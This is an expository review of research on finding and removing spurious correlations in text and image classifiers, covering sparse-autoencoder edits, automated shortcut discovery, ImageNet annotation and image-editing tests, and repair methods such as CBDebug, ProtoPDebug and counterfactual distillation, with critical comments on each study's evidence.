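Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoders with simpler ways of training probes on a language model's activations. Simple methods without autoencoders achieved similar results in identifying spurious correlations, a task where autoencoders had at first looked promising. A developer with no autoencoder for the model may therefore lose little by starting with an ordinary probe.

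*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing sparse autoencoders, includes an automatic version of SHIFT called Spurious Correlation Removal. It trains a biased classifier, removes the features most closely associated with the unwanted signal, and calculates

$$S=\frac{A_{\text{edited}}-A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{balanced}}-A_{\text{biased}}}.$$

The $A$ terms are accuracies on the intended task after the edit, before the edit, and for a classifier trained on balanced data. A score of 1 means that the edit recovered all the lost accuracy. Marks and colleagues' edit without refitting would score (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. The automatic version selects features by their association with the unwanted attribute, so somebody must already have named that attribute. It therefore tests whether an autoencoder separates the two signals, but not whether a person would notice the unwanted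 one.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concludes that researchers should not use this test to evaluate autoencoders. When the edit removed 500 features, the autoencoders' scores fell with more training. With the standard setting of ten features, this happened for two of four autoencoders. Chanin also trained autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and found that better autoencoders tended to score worse when the edit removed many features.

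These problems cast doubt on small improvements measured by the test. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way to train autoencoders, reports consistently higher scores on the language model Pythia-160M. On Gemma 2 2B, standard training was marginally better when few features were active, and the new method was better otherwise. Chanin estimates that scores from two single runs must differ by about 0.03 with ten features removed, or 0.09 with 500, for the difference to be reliable.

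The audit undermines the benchmark more than it undermines SHIFT with a human judge. Lee and colleagues raise an objection that applies to both. If an autoencoder's training text links gender closely with profession, a feature it learns may function differently in text without that link, and removing the feature may not correct the bias. The autoencoders behind SHIFT were less exposed to this problem because they were trained on a broad collection of text rather than on the biographies.

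### UNMASK: proposing shortcuts and testing them by editing

SHIFT starts with the model's internal features and asks a person what they mean. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, start with readable descriptions and test whether the model depends on them. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, such as a check for "never" in the second of two sentences.
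2. The system corrects faulty code, merges duplicates and keeps the patterns that correlate with a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. It looks at examples where the pattern is present but its usual label is wrong. If the classifier predicts that label unusually often, the pattern goes on to the next step.
4. GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern has gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the meaning.
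5. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the edits reliably lower the probability of the associated label.

The edits are not always sound. In a check of 100 accepted ones, 94 preserved the correct label.

Ravuru and Srivastava first tested models trained on MultiNLI, the dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. The system selected ten patterns, including negation and several kinds of word overlap between the sentences. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related language model. One pattern was "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. It multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten in the data, but neither model depended on it.

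On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, the system again selected ten patterns. Six contained identity words, which together covered all eight groups that human annotators had labelled except "male" and "female". The top ten results of a simpler search for single words associated with toxicity were all insults. The edits indicated that both models used all ten patterns, but a single edit often removed several patterns. When each edit had to remove one pattern and keep the others, nine of the ten patterns passed for BERT.

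The code can also sort the training examples into groups without human labels. Ravuru and Srivastava balanced these groups and refitted BERT's decision layer on them, which raised worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 70.1% with hand-labelled groups. For MultiNLI, a different repair method raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points on HANS, a test set designed to expose shortcuts such as word overlap.

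Film reviews served as a control, since words such as "excellent" are legitimate evidence of a positive opinion. The system could test five patterns on one dataset of film reviews and eight on another, and it confirmed none. Wong and colleagues' word replacements usually changed the predicted sentiment, but they reversed the meaning, while the edits in this test preserved it. Both results fit a classifier that responds to the opinion in a review and doesn't depend on a particular word. The control used only one model and one training run.

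### Biases that word clouds miss

A word cloud gives each word one average score, so it cannot represent a cue that depends on word order. "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge", but a classifier that relies on word overlap may predict that it does. The two sentences contain the same words, none of which is suspicious on its own. UNMASK can detect this shortcut because its code compares whole sentences. It can also count words or list items, which a word cloud would not show.

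Some shortcuts become visible only when part of the input is missing. Lee and colleagues describe models that could predict the relation between two sentences from only one of them. A developer can test for this by hiding the other sentence, without having to guess which words matter.

Marks and colleagues found sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M that detect the start of a relative clause and help the model choose between singular and plural verbs. However, their annotators often described features by topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. A person using SHIFT could make the same mistake and keep a feature that should be removed.

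Dialect would be harder still, because it combines spelling, grammar and many common words. A toxicity classifier biased against a dialect might respond slightly to each of these, so that no single word scores high enough to appear in a cloud. The cue could even be a missing word, as in "she late" for "she is late". Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that their system cannot find biases of topic or style that can't be stated as a definite rule about the text. To test for a dialect bias, a developer would need people who know the dialect to rewrite whole comments, keeping the meaning and degree of hostility the same, and would then compare the scores of each original and its rewrite.

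## Finding and confirming spurious correlations in an image classifier

Finding a cue takes more human work in an image classifier than in a text classifier, because a program cannot split a photograph into words and count them. Wong and colleagues paid people on Mechanical Turk to describe the patterns that ImageNet features respond to and to say which patterns lie outside the object. They then edited photographs to check whether some of these patterns change the network's predictions.

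### Asking what two classes have in common

The study used a standard ResNet-50, once with its original dense decision layer and once with a sparse one. Wong and colleagues set up each task as follows:

1. Pick two classes at random that share a deep feature, with a weight above 5% of the maximum for both.
2. For each class, take the three images that activate the feature most.
3. Show the six images under their class names, ask whether they share a prominent pattern, and ask for a description in the annotator's own words.
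4. For each class separately, ask whether the pattern is part of the object or of its surroundings.

There were 1,000 class pairs for each decision layer. Five people attempted each task, with the same weighted vote as in the simulation study.

Images from the second class help an annotator separate the pattern that activates the feature from everything else the images share. Suppose a feature responds to chain-link fences. Its top three pictures of baseball players probably also share caps, uniforms and grass, and an annotator who saw only those pictures could mistake any of these for the pattern. If the other three pictures show dogs in a kennel, the annotator can rule out caps and uniforms. Asking about each class separately also matters, because a fence is background in pictures of baseball players but is the object itself in ImageNet's "chainlink fence" class.

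Singla and Feizi (2021) object in *Salient ImageNet* that images from different classes can still share several patterns, and that the annotators had no highlighted region to guide them. If the kennel also stood on grass, the annotators would have to guess between the grass and the fence.

Annotators identified the shared pattern in "20% more cases" for the sparse layer than for the dense one. The paper's text does not state whether this is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If the success rate for the dense layer were 50%, a relative increase of 20% would give 60%, while an increase of 20 percentage points would give 70%. Annotators most often described patterns of colour and shape.

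Annotators also judged a smaller share of the sparse layer's patterns to be spurious. This may mean that the sparse layer relies less on surroundings, but annotators could only judge patterns they had recognised, and they recognised fewer for the dense layer. A layer with a smaller spurious share can also have just as many spurious patterns if annotators recognise more of its patterns. For example, 30% of 500 patterns and 25% of 600 are both 150. The study did not cover features that a layer uses for only one class, because every task needed a pair of classes.

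The clearest advantage of sparsity here is that it reduces the amount of work. Each task covered one feature for two classes and cost 35 cents in annotator pay. At that price, checking a whole sparse layer with 25 features per class would take about 12,500 tasks and cost about \$4,400. Checking every weight in the dense layer would take about a million tasks and cost about \$360,000.

### Editing a photograph to test a cue

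The annotations show that a pattern appears in images that activate a feature, but the feature may be responding to something else in them. Wong and colleagues therefore added some of the patterns to photographs from other classes. They marked the region to change by hand, downloaded pictures of the pattern from the internet, and blended the two images:

$$x_{\text{edited}}=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot p.$$

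Here $x$ is the original photograph, $p$ is the picture of the pattern, and the mask $m$ is near 1 where the pattern should appear and 0 elsewhere. $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication.

Annotators had marked a chain-link fence as a spurious cue for "ballplayer", ImageNet's label for a baseball player. *Debuggable Deep Networks*, a blog post about the work, describes adding fences behind people playing basketball and tennis. The network had correctly labelled the original photographs "basketball" or "racket", but it labelled the edited versions "ballplayer". Adding water to pictures of other things changed their label to "snorkel".

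Wong and colleagues report that such edits consistently changed the sparse model's predictions and, in some cases, the dense model's. For someone debugging the original network, the dense model's response is what matters. The paper shows examples but gives no success rate, so it is unclear how many of the annotators' spurious patterns would pass this test.

An edit also covers part of the original picture. If the new fence hides a basketball hoop, the network loses evidence for "basketball" while gaining evidence for "ballplayer". To separate the two effects, the developer could use the same mask to paste in a plain wall. If the fence produces "ballplayer" and the wall does not, hiding the hoop is not enough to explain the new prediction.

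The fence edits show that adding a fence can make the network predict a baseball player where there is none, but not that the network needs a fence to recognise a real one. To test that, the developer would have to remove fences from baseball photographs.

### Errors caused by a single feature

A developer can also start from the network's mistakes. In a linear decision layer, it is easy to calculate how much each feature contributed to a wrong answer. If the correct class is $l$ and the network predicted $p$, the contribution of feature $i$ is

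$$\gamma_i=(w_{pi}-w_{li})\,f_i(x).$$

The gap between the two class scores is the sum of these contributions plus the difference between the intercepts. Setting a feature to zero removes its contribution, so the correct class scores higher than the predicted one if the contribution is larger than the gap.

Suppose a basketball photograph scores 5.0 for "ballplayer" and 4.4 for "basketball" (invented numbers). A fence feature has an activation of 1.5, with a weight of 0.8 for "ballplayer" and 0.1 for "basketball", so it contributes $(0.8-0.1)\times1.5=1.05$ to the gap between the scores, which is only 0.6. Without the feature, "ballplayer" scores 3.8 and "basketball" 4.25, so the network classifies the photograph correctly.

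Wong and colleagues report that zeroing one feature in this way corrects over 30% of the sparse model's mistakes on ImageNet. Their appendix gives 26%, or 5,673 images, for the adversarially trained network they used in the next experiment.

These percentages are a poor estimate of how many errors come from spurious cues. Choosing the feature requires knowing the correct label, and when two classes have almost the same score, removing any sizeable contribution to the wrong class will put the correct one ahead. A sparse layer also sums fewer terms, so each term tends to matter more. It would help to know how often zeroing a single feature turns a correct prediction into a wrong one.

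The researchers then tested whether people could see what had triggered the error. They showed five annotators each of 1,330 randomly chosen misclassified images, without naming either class. Each image appeared beside visualisations of two features. One was the feature that most favoured the correct class. The other was either the feature responsible for the error or, as a control, one picked at random from all 2,048.

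| Feature shown | Annotators said it matched the image (%) | Annotators said it matched better than the correct class's feature (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the error | 70.7 | 60.1 |
| Random | 16.6 | 10.6 |

In most of these images, then, the feature was responding to something people could also see. The error came from the decision layer, which gave that pattern too much weight for the wrong class or too little for the right one, rather than from the feature misfiring. The control is weak, though, because a random feature may be barely active on the image. A stronger control would have used a feature that was strongly active but did not cause the error.

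The more features two classes share in the sparse layer, the more often the model confuses them. The adversarially trained network confused piers and suspension bridges in 16% of cases in one direction and 24% in the other. To find out why, a developer can inspect the features that the two classes share.

Singla and Feizi point out that any search that starts from a network's errors, including an earlier one of Singla's, can miss spurious correlations. If a network recognises ducks by the water around them, and every duck in the test set is on water, the network makes no mistakes and the search finds nothing.

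### Salient ImageNet

To avoid this problem, Singla and Feizi ignored the errors and inspected the features that contribute most to each class. They took their features from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and ranked them by

$$\text{importance}_{ij}=\bar f_j(i)\times w_{ij},$$

where $\bar f_j(i)$ is the average activation of feature $j$ on training images that the network assigns to class $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the feature's weight for that class. Ranking by weight alone would favour features that have a large weight but are rarely active.

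Mechanical Turk workers judged whether each of the top five features for 232 ImageNet classes responded to the main object, a separate object or the background. For each feature, they saw the five images that activated it most, a heat map over each image, and versions of the images altered to increase the activation. The altered images help when a heat map covers two things. One heat map included both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the feature responded to the wires.

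Workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features (14%) to be spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes (40%) had at least one spurious feature. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. The researchers chose classes on which networks did especially well or badly, so these percentages do not describe ImageNet as a whole. The features ranked fourth and fifth were spurious more often than those ranked higher, so checking only five per class probably misses many others.

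Five images may not show everything a feature responds to. For each feature, Singla and Feizi therefore collected the class's 65 most activating images and showed new workers heat maps for the top five and bottom five of these. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers said both sets highlighted the same thing. This check covers only the most activating 5% of images in one class, so a feature could still respond to something else in the remaining images or in other classes.

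The resulting dataset has 52,521 images with masks for the main object's features, which the paper calls core features, and for the spurious ones. Researchers can use it to test any ImageNet classifier, not just the network that supplied the features. The test adds random noise $z$ to the masked region:

$$x_{\text{noisy}}=x+\sigma\,(z\odot m).$$

Singla and Feizi added noise to the region instead of blacking it out because networks are not trained on images with blacked-out regions, so a drop in accuracy might only reflect how unfamiliar such images are.

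A standard ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drakes (male ducks) in the original pictures. Noise with $\sigma=0.25$ on any one spurious region, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while the same noise on any one core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious region lowered accuracy at least 20% more than noise on some core region. That criterion is lenient because it compares only the two features that differ most, whereas for drakes every spurious region mattered more than every core one.

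Across all classes, four standard networks lost about as much accuracy from noise on spurious regions as from noise on core regions. Singla and Feizi conclude that the networks do not distinguish between the two kinds of region. Good performance on the original images did not predict resistance to noise. One network recognised every triumphal arch and every ostrich in the original images. When the researchers added strong noise to the spurious regions, it still recognised about 40% of the arches but almost none of the ostriches.

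Backgrounds often take up more of the picture than objects, so adding noise to them should do more harm. The researchers repeated the comparison with about the same total amount of noise in both regions and found similar trends. However, they chose a noise level that let people still recognise what was in the picture, so the water remained visible in the noisy images of drakes. The test therefore shows that predictions are sensitive to changes in the water region, which is weaker evidence than replacing the water with grass would provide.

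Singla and Feizi also say that Wong and colleagues' approach cannot analyse the failures of standard networks. This criticism fits the single-feature error study, which showed annotators an adversarially trained model, but not the study with pairs of classes. Singla and Feizi take their own features from an adversarially trained network, so their dataset can leave out a cue that only the standard network uses.

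### Testing the cue without the object

A more demanding test is to show the network the cue without the object. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) searched ImageNet for what they call harmful spurious features, and confirmed them by showing that the cue alone triggers the class. For the ducks, this would mean the network labeling a picture of an empty pond "drake".

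This test avoids some of the problems with editing, because a real photograph of an empty pond has no pasted edges, no added noise, and no duck whose appearance could explain the answer. However, it finds only the strongest cues. It would miss a bias if water led the network to label a goose as a drake when it was unsure, but wasn't enough to make it label an empty pond as a drake.

Neuhaus and colleagues inspected what they call neural PCA components rather than individual features. Principal component analysis (PCA) combines quantities that vary together into a smaller set of components. This suits a dense network, which may spread one pattern over many features, none of which looks important by itself. Unlike a sparse decision layer, which drops features, PCA merges them, so the developer can examine the original network without refitting its last layer.

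Neuhaus and colleagues compiled the cues they found into a dataset, Spurious ImageNet, which measures how far any ImageNet classifier relies on them. They also offer a repair, SpuFix, that needs no retraining. The test is useful for newer models because it does not depend on their architecture. A developer could apply it to CLIP or SigLIP 2, which Zaazou and Thomas found vulnerable to background cues, by having the model choose among ImageNet's class names. The test would cover only the cues already found, and a model trained on other data may rely on different ones.

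### Planted patches and a medical artefact

Nobody can tell how many cues the ImageNet studies missed, because there is no complete list. Planting a cue solves this problem but makes the test less realistic. Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, trained a small network on CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs. In 90% of the pictures, they added a red patch to cats and a blue patch to dogs. The network was 96.5% accurate on test pictures with the same patches and 54% accurate when the patch colours were random, so it had learned little about the animals.

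Their method leaves the network unchanged and groups its activity. They recorded the activations at four layers for 10,000 pictures and used a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, to sort each layer's activations into two groups, or three at the last layer. The sequence of groups that a picture falls into is its cluster path. There are 24 possible paths, but nearly all the pictures followed one of three:

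| Path | Pictures | Cats | Dogs | Patch colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 → 1 → 1 → 1 | 4,578 | 52 | 4,526 | blue in 4,576 |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 0 | 4,572 | 4,531 | 41 | red in 4,567 |
| 1 → 0 → 0 → 2 | 847 | 416 | 431 | mixed |

Most blue patches are on dogs, so the large numbers in the table would be similar if the network had sorted the pictures by animal. The cats on the "dog" path and the dogs on the "cat" path are more informative. Only two pictures on the "dog" path lacked a blue patch, so at least 50 of the 52 cats on that path had one. Likewise, at least 36 of the 41 dogs on the "cat" path had red patches. These animals followed the path that matched their patch colour, as expected if the network uses colour.

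Kroeger and Bindschaedler describe their paths as a statistical correlation, not a causal account of the network. The evidence that colour drives the predictions comes from randomising the patches, which a developer who already knows the cue can do without clustering. The paths might help someone find the cue by grouping pictures that the network treats alike, but the researchers already knew the cue because they had planted it. On a task with five hair colours, a second model that saw only the paths reproduced 90% of the network's predictions, so the paths leave out some of what the network does.

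When Nauta and colleagues trained PIP-Net on medical images, its prototypes made unwanted text in X-rays easy to spot. A printed letter can become a prototype as readily as a piece of bone, and if that prototype has a positive weight for a diagnosis, it adds directly to the diagnosis's score. A developer can check that the prototype depends on the text by covering the letter and seeing whether the prototype's score falls.

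### Deciding whether a cue is spurious

Singla and Feizi count a feature as core only if it is always part of the object's definition. Wong and colleagues similarly test whether a pattern lies in the object's surroundings. But a pattern's location is only a rough guide to whether the classifier is wrong to rely on it. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their blog post that the right definition may depend on context.

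The rule misses spurious cues that lie on the object itself. In one of the study's examples, the feature responsible for an error detected red tips, which the network had learned to associate with maracas. The proposed fix is to add training pictures of maracas without red tips. But an annotator would correctly say that the tips are part of the maraca, so the pattern would count as non-spurious, even though many maracas have no red on them.

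It also misses cues with no particular location, such as gender in the hair-colour classifier described earlier. Singla and Feizi warn that their method may not find reliance on gender or race, because heat maps and altered images cannot show it. A heat map might cover the whole head, which a worker would probably classify as part of the main object.

An object's surroundings can be good evidence of its class. A space bar is almost always part of a keyboard, so it is sensible for a network to use the neighbouring keys, even though they lie outside the object. But the keys don't help distinguish "space bar" from "computer keyboard", another ImageNet class, so a network that relied on them alone would confuse the two. Its fault would be giving the keys too much weight.

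The editing test gives a more direct criterion. A cue is harmful if changing it makes the prediction wrong while the correct answer stays the same. By that standard, relying on the fence behind the basketball players is clearly a fault, because they are still playing basketball after the fence is changed. For water and ducks, the harm depends on what users photograph. Relying on water makes the classifier more accurate for ducks on a pond and less accurate for ducks in a farmyard.

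## Removing a spurious feature and retraining the model

Once a developer has confirmed that a feature relies on a spurious cue, the quickest repair is to set the feature's weights in the decision layer to zero. Refitting the layer takes more work but leaves the feature extractor unchanged. The slowest repair is to correct the training data so that the cue no longer predicts the label, then retrain some or all of the network. The two quicker repairs often fail if the training data are not corrected.

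### Deleting the feature

The invented classifier from the first section labeled an image "waterbird" when $\text{bill}+3\times\text{water}-2$ was above zero. Deleting the water feature leaves $\text{bill}-2$, which is never positive, so the model now labels every image "landbird". Changing the intercept from −2 to −0.5 would make every label correct, because the bill feature still works, but deleting a feature doesn't change the intercept. In a real network, the remaining features may also be too weak to do the task, because the model could rely on the background during training.

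A second problem is that other features may carry the same information. If the network also has a feature for reeds, which mostly grow beside water, the model can still infer the background from reeds after the water feature is deleted. SHIFT, which edits features inside a language model, worked well in its own test, but it deleted 55 features there.

Enouen and Galhotra measured how well deletion works, using the spurious concepts students had marked in the six sessions described earlier. They applied each student's choices to a PIP-Net and a post-hoc concept bottleneck model, and compared several repairs, including their own method, CBDebug. The table gives worst-group accuracy and its standard deviation across sessions (or across three training runs for the unrepaired models). In MetaShift, the task is to tell cats from dogs, and the spurious cue is whether the picture was taken indoors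 or outdoors.

| Repair | PIP-Net, Waterbirds (%) | Post-hoc model, Waterbirds (%) | PIP-Net, MetaShift (%) | Post-hoc model, MetaShift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 ± 2.7 | 25.8 ± 3.0 | 52.4 ± 2.0 | 84.5 ± 2.2 |
| Delete the marked concepts | 74.4 ± 2.2 | 13.9 ± 15.8 | 55.0 ± 2.6 | 73.9 ± 15.0 |
| Delete, then retrain on the same data | 72.5 ± 1.0 | 33.2 ± 6.4 | 53.3 ± 2.1 | 84.4 ± 2.7 |
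| CBDebug | 79.4 ± 4.3 | 51.9 ± 16.2 | 57.3 ± 3.1 | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

Deletion helped PIP-Net slightly and made the post-hoc model much worse. Enouen and Galhotra suggest this is because the post-hoc model used only about 10 to 30 concepts, while PIP-Net used 100 to 200 and so had more left to rely on. Spurious features are easier to find in a very sparse model, but if they are right, such a model also has less to rely on once those features are deleted.

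Two students gave feedback on each model. On Waterbirds, their choices agreed 97.9% of the time for PIP-Net's image patches but only 51.4% for the post-hoc model's written concepts, so some of the variation between sessions may come from differences in the students' feedback.

### Retraining on the same data

Retraining on unchanged data can bring the bias back. In the Waterbirds training set, water still predicts the label, so the model does better on that set if it finds another way to detect water. For PIP-Net, retraining undid most of the small gain from deletion.

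Before the repair, the post-hoc model's five most important concepts for waterbirds included "harbor" and "lake", and its five for landbirds included "forest" and "tree". After deletion and ordinary retraining, "water" appeared in the list for waterbirds and "bamboo" in the list for landbirds. Similarly, on MetaShift, "bedroom" replaced "bookcase" in the list for cats.

The students could not prevent these substitutions, because they saw only the concepts that the model was using, and the concept bank contained hundreds more. The developer could repeat the process until no substitutes remained, or delete every background concept from the bank at the start. Neither option would remove background information that had leaked into the scores for bird concepts.

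### Refitting the final layer on balanced data

Kirichenko and colleagues deal with this problem by changing the data used for the refit. They freeze the feature extractor and refit the final layer on a set with equally many examples from every group. Half the waterbirds in this set are on land, so the background no longer helps to tell the classes apart. The method relies on the network already having good features for the bird, and their test with plain grey backgrounds suggested that it does.

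According to Delzer and Bender, the original version of this method, Deep Feature Reweighting, used a balanced set about a quarter of the size of the training set. That was enough to match group DRO, Sagawa and colleagues' method, which updates the whole network and gives more weight to groups with a high loss. The balanced examples should come from data the network has not trained on, because reusing training images reduces the improvement.

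The smallest group limits the size of the balanced set. The Waterbirds training set has only 56 images of waterbirds on land, so a balanced set drawn from it could have at most 224 images. The developer would also need to know each image's group. Refitting cannot help much if the network has poor features for the object, as in Kirichenko and colleagues' test with artificial images.

### Using concept scores as labels in CBDebug

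CBDebug doesn't need group labels because it uses the model's own concept scores. After a person marks concepts such as "lake" and "forest" as spurious, the method records how strongly each training image activates them. An image might score 0.9 for "lake" and 0.1 for "forest". These scores serve as approximate labels for the image's background.

The next step, called permutation weighting, gives each image a weight that reduces the link between these scores and the class. Enouen and Galhotra make a copy of the data and shuffle the class labels, which breaks any link between label and background. They then train a classifier to tell the original data from the shuffled copy, given only an image's label and its scores for the spurious concepts. If the classifier assigns a probability $\eta$ that the combination comes from the shuffled copy, the image gets the weight

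$$u=\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

A waterbird with a low score for "lake" is rare in the original data but common in the shuffled copy. If $\eta$ is 0.8, its weight is $0.8/0.2=4$. A waterbird with a high score for "lake" is typical of the original data, so $\eta$ might be 0.2, which gives a weight of $0.2/0.8=0.25$. To make the weights more reliable, Enouen and Galhotra average them over five shuffles and calculate each image's weight with a classifier that was not trained on that image.

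With exact background labels, the ideal weights could be calculated from the group sizes. If bird type and background were unrelated, the training set would have about $1{,}113\times3{,}554/4{,}795=825$ waterbirds on land. It has 56, so each should have a weight of about 14.7. The table compares these ideal weights with the average weights that CBDebug calculated from one student's feedback.

| Group | Training images | Ideal weight | CBDebug's average weight |
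|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.78 | 1.1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 5.2 | 2.9 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.27 | 0.6 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 14.7 | 7.1 |

CBDebug's weights favour the right groups but only weaken the link between bird type and background. With these weights, about 61% of waterbirds are on water, down from 95%, while about 12% of landbirds are on water. The ideal weights would bring both figures to 26%.

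Reweighting also makes training unstable when a few images have very large weights, so CBDebug's last step before retraining is to alter some of the other images. It subtracts each weight from the largest one, rescales the results to between 0 and 1, and squares them to get the probability of altering each image. If the weights ran from 0.5 to 4.5, for example, CBDebug would certainly alter an image with a weight of 0.5, alter one with a weight of 2.5 with probability $0.5^2=0.25$, and leave one with a weight of 4.5 unchanged.

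For PIP-Net, the alteration pastes in patches that strongly activate the spurious concepts. For the post-hoc model, it blends the photograph with an artificial picture of one concept, in a ratio of three to one. A photograph of a waterbird on a lake might gain some bamboo but keep the label "waterbird". But the method chooses at random among the marked concepts, so it can also add more water to a picture of a lake, which does not weaken the link between water and that label.

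Enouen and Galhotra then retrained all of PIP-Net for half as many passes through the data as before. In the post-hoc model, they retrained only the final layer.

### How much of the improvement is reliable

CBDebug had the highest worst-group accuracy of the four options in every column of the earlier table. Its largest improvement, for the post-hoc model on Waterbirds, is also the least reassuring. The average of 51.9% is barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and results varied widely between repairs, with a standard deviation of 16.2 points across six sessions. Enouen and Galhotra acknowledge that this model is highly sensitive to chance in training.

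Combining the two parts of CBDebug, reweighting and altered images, did not always work better than using one alone. On Waterbirds, PIP-Net reached 74.2% with reweighting alone, 75.5% with altered images alone and 79.4% with both. The post-hoc model did slightly better with reweighting alone (55.6%) than with both, and scored 25.9% with altered images alone.

Some of PIP-Net's gain may be possible without human feedback. Learning from Failure, which uses the way the model learns each example to estimate which ones go against the bias, reached 75.4% on Waterbirds, an improvement nearly half as large as CBDebug's. Just Train Twice, another such method, brought no improvement. These methods don't let the developer decide which cues the model may keep.

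Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with a language model, GPT-3.5, which judged the post-hoc model's concepts by name. For hair colour on CelebA, CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. The original model's leading concept for dark hair was "male face". After the repair, the leading concepts included the relevant "dark color", but also "granite", "mirror" and "house". The repair removed the most obvious gender concept, but the resulting model did not clearly use hair.

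### Forbidding individual prototypes

An older method, ProtoPDebug, changes what the network may learn and leaves the data alone. Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, designed it for ProtoPNet. It works in rounds:

1. For each prototype, the user looks at the training images that activate it most.
2. If the prototype responds to a spurious cue, the method cuts out the region responsible and adds it to a list of forbidden patches, either for one class or for all.
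3. The user can also add good prototypes to a list of patches to remember.
4. The network trains further, with a penalty for matching forbidden patches and a reward for matching remembered ones.
5. The rounds continue until the user finds no more spurious prototypes.

The penalty, or forgetting loss, is

$$\frac{1}{v}\sum_{y=1}^{v}\;\max_{p\in P_y,\;f\in F_y}\text{act}(p,f),$$

where $v$ is the number of classes, $P_y$ contains the prototypes of class $y$, $F_y$ contains its forbidden patches, and $\text{act}(p,f)$ is how strongly prototype $p$ responds to patch $f$. Only the strongest forbidden match in each class counts. With three classes whose strongest matches are 3.0, 0.6 and 0, the penalty is 1.2. It stays in place throughout training, which discourages the network from learning the same cue again.

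Bontempelli and colleagues developed the method as a less laborious alternative to marking irrelevant pixels, because a mask drawn on one photograph applies only to that photograph. In their example, a blue square appears in every training photograph of one seabird, the crested auklet. Forbidding the square once covers every image that contains it. They report better results than pixel-based methods with a fraction of the annotation work.

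In Enouen and Galhotra's comparison, ProtoPDebug did not help PIP-Net. Worst-group accuracy was 71.6% on Waterbirds, compared with 71.9% for the unrepaired model, and stayed at 52.4% on MetaShift. Enouen and Galhotra developed a competing method, they ran the test on a different kind of prototype network, and their description of it mentions only the forgetting loss. ProtoPDebug may also have failed because lakes and forests vary from picture to picture, whereas a blue square always looks the same. A network can avoid the forbidden patches and still learn a prototype for some other stretch of water, since this still helps it predict the labels in the training data.

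ProtoPDebug can forbid a cue for one class and allow it for another, which CBDebug cannot do. This matters for a cue like the chain-link fence, which is spurious for only some ImageNet classes.

### When there are only eight counterexamples

Delzer and Bender tested repairs under much harsher conditions in April 2026. They trained small ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 800 images and kept 200 for validation. The groups that contradicted the spurious correlation had eight training images and two validation images each. They made two versions of each of four datasets, one with two such groups and one with a single group. The spurious cues were the brightness of the background behind a square, the opacity of a watermark on photographs of faces, the gender of people in a hair-colour task, and the tint of tissue slides from two hospitals. A ninth dataset, of ovarian follicles, was larger and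 had a natural correlation between a follicle's size and its stage of growth.

Besides last-layer retraining and group DRO, they tested three methods that came out of research on explaining networks. Two of these, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, represent the cue as a direction $v$ in the network's activations, estimated from examples with and without the cue. P-ClArC inserts a step that changes an activation vector $a$ to

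$$a-v\,(v\cdot a)+v\,(v\cdot z),$$

where $v$ has length 1 and $z$ is the average activation of images without the cue. If $v$ points along the first coordinate, $a$ is (3, 2) and $z$ is (0.5, 1), the result is (0.5, 2). Every image then appears to have the same amount of the cue. RR-ClArC instead retrains the network with a penalty for changing its output along $v$.

The third, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), creates new training images. A generative model alters each photograph until the biased classifier changes its prediction, and a teacher judges whether the correct label has changed too. For example, making a watermark more opaque might change the prediction from "not smiling" to "smiling" even though the mouth is the same. The teacher rejects the new label, and the altered photograph joins the training set as "not smiling", adding to the very few examples of non-smiling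 faces with opaque watermarks.

The table shows means over the nine datasets, calculated from Delzer and Bender's results with correct group labels.

| Method | Group labels | Mean accuracy across groups (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | 64.7 | 22.3 |
| Last-layer retraining | needed | 68.8 | 35.8 |
| Group DRO | needed | 71.3 | 48.4 |
| P-ClArC | needed | 75.2 | 47.9 |
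| RR-ClArC | needed | 78.9 | 60.5 |
| CFKD | not needed | 84.1 | 63.4 |

CFKD had the highest mean accuracy across groups on six of the nine datasets, and Delzer and Bender call it the most consistently effective method. Its lead in worst-group accuracy was smaller, and it came first on only four datasets. On one version of the tissue slides, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%, and Delzer and Bender could not work out why.

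Delzer and Bender have a stake in CFKD, since Bender was the lead author of the 2023 paper that introduced it and both worked on a 2025 paper about it. The design of their comparison also gave CFKD an advantage, because its teacher, which stood in for a human expert, was a network trained on unbiased data. The other methods had no comparable source of information about the right answers. Delzer and Bender wanted every method to start from the same data, so last-layer retraining had to reuse training images, which they acknowledge probably made it less effective.

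On most datasets, last-layer retraining barely changed the final layer because it reused 32 balanced images that the network had already memorised, so the error on them was close to zero. The follicle dataset had 372 balanced images, and the network initially classified only 81.6% of them correctly. On this dataset, last-layer retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%, the best result of any method.

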